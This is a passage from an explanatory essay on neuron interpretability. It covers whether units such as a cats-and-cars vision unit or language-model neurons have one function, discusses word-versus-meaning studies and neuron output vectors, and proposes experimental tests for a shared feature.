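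For the cat and car unit, the relevant baseline is how often people find a shared feature when there is none. A researcher could create artificial units that each combine two output units of a classifier, such as goldfish and umbrella, and show their top patches to people who don't know how the units were made. If these people find a convincing shared shape for half of the pairs, finding one for cats and cars is weak evidence, but the V is much more credible if they almost never find one.

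Cammarata's team also tested written descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons in language models. One AI agent described a neuron, and another wrote new texts from the description alone. DeepTech深科技 reports that 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of texts that were similar in meaning but should not have activated it. The test rules out descriptions that are far too broad. But, as with the generated images in *CoSy*, a description that covers only one of a neuron's two functions can still pass.

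Other researchers have mostly criticised the essay's wider conclusions. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an article in MIT Technology Review in which Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

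These objections could all be right even if unit 4e:55 detects only V shapes, because a network whose units each have one function can still be hard to understand. Measurements by inneratom-ai offer some support for this. Larger language models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

### The same word or the same meaning

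In a language model, a neuron may respond to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers. It could be storing two concepts or just responding to the word. To separate these explanations, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, varied word and meaning independently, using 407 words with at least two distinct senses. They measured how similar the neurons' activations were for pairs of sentences.

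| Pair of sentences | Word | Meaning | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two about a bank that lends | Same | Same | Highest |
| A bank that lends, a river bank | Same | Different | Second |
| A word and its synonym | Different | Same | Third |
| Two unrelated words | Different | Different | Lowest |

The order was the same in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a ratio:

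R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

They found that the effects of word and meaning are roughly additive. If a shared word adds w to the similarity and a shared meaning adds m, then R = (w − m)/(w + m), and the word's share of the total effect is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to 65%.

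Ait Hou and Hwa also computed R for the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, and concluded that the effect isn't simply inherited from the input. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-2's embeddings already have an R of 0.71, which its first layer barely exceeds and every later layer falls below. The numbers fit a simpler account in which word identity enters with the input and the layers gradually dilute it.

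The design shows that word identity can make neurons look polysemantic, but not that it explains most such neurons. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. But correcting the standard score for shared words reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2. Ait Hou and Hwa describe the correction as conservative, so the true share may be higher.

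Ait Hou and Hwa also found that 18% to 36% of the active features in sparse autoencoders respond about equally to both senses of a word. One such feature fired for 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and for 47.5% of all inputs. They interpret it as encoding word form, but a feature that fires on nearly half of all inputs will fail to distinguish most things, including the senses of a word.

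### What a unit contributes

The methods so far evaluate a unit by what activates it. But a unit also affects later layers, and unrelated inputs may have the same effect there. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose seemingly unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat". A tool that used only the preceding text would miss this pattern.

Shone and Dunlap examine this effect directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a study from Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they explain that a neuron in a language model multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the model's running state. The input determines only how much of the vector the neuron adds and with which sign. Shone and Dunlap translate the vector into the words it makes more likely.

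One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Clustering the two questions by topic would put them far apart, although the neuron does the same thing for both. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

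This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input. The result is also partly due to each neuron having just one output vector. The 1% would be more surprising if the same method usually found several unrelated concepts in random vectors.

A channel's effect on the output is easy to examine in the last stage of ResNet-50, because the network averages each channel over its 49 positions and multiplies the result by one weight for each class. A researcher could use these weights to check whether channel 1680 supports only classes with columns or foliage, or also fences and radiators.

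Outputs can also mislead. A V detector would be useful evidence for both cats and cars, so its output could look polysemantic even though it detects one shape. The "John" neuron is the opposite case, with unrelated inputs and one effect. Whether either unit has "one function" depends on whether the researcher uses "function" to mean what the unit detects or what it contributes.

### Testing for a shared feature

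For a vision unit, the most direct test shows it the supposed common feature without the usual objects. The design of Ait Hou and Hwa carries over well, with shape in place of word and object in place of meaning:

| Images | If the unit detects a V | If it detects cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cats with pointed ears, cars with a V-shaped front | High | High |
| Flames, water jets and drawn V shapes | High | Low |
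| Cats with folded ears, cars with a rounded front | Low | High |
| Balls and plates | Low | Low |

The second and third rows distinguish between the explanations. Someone who can't see the unit's activations should choose the images, and each row should have enough of them to estimate an average. High activations in both rows would suggest that the unit responds to the shape and to the objects. A low response to drawn shapes alone would mean little, because line drawings differ from the photographs the network learned from. It is therefore better to include photographs, and drawings with realistic texture and shading.

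The second test selects new top patches from another dataset. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire's work with the related point that one purpose of interpretability is to explain what models do in situations outside their training data.

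For unit 4e:55, a useful second dataset would contain no cats or cars. Some images will rank highest in any dataset, so the researcher should compare the activations as well as look at the patches. In the example with 2,000 V-shaped crops, removing the cats and cars leaves 100 other crops, which should activate a V detector about as strongly as the cats and cars did. A unit for cats and cars would have much lower top activations on the remaining crops. The researcher should also measure how much top activations drop for other units in the layer, since a new dataset may lower activations in general.

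A third test examines what drives the unit. The researcher clusters the top patches once by appearance, using an image encoder, and once by the lower-layer units that contributed to each activation, as PURE does. If cats activate the unit through detectors for ears and whiskers, and cars through detectors for headlights and grilles, the two groupings will agree. The researcher can measure the agreement with adjusted mutual information and shuffle the labels to test whether it exceeds chance.

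Showing that the unit has one function requires positive evidence that the same lower units, such as detectors for slanted edges, drive its response to both groups. Low agreement between the clusters by cause and by appearance is not enough, because clusters formed from noisy contributions would also disagree with appearance. High agreement doesn't prove that the unit has more than one function, because a dog-face detector could use different lower units to detect left-facing and right-facing heads. Channel 1721 might then split cleanly by both cause and appearance and still respond only to dog faces.
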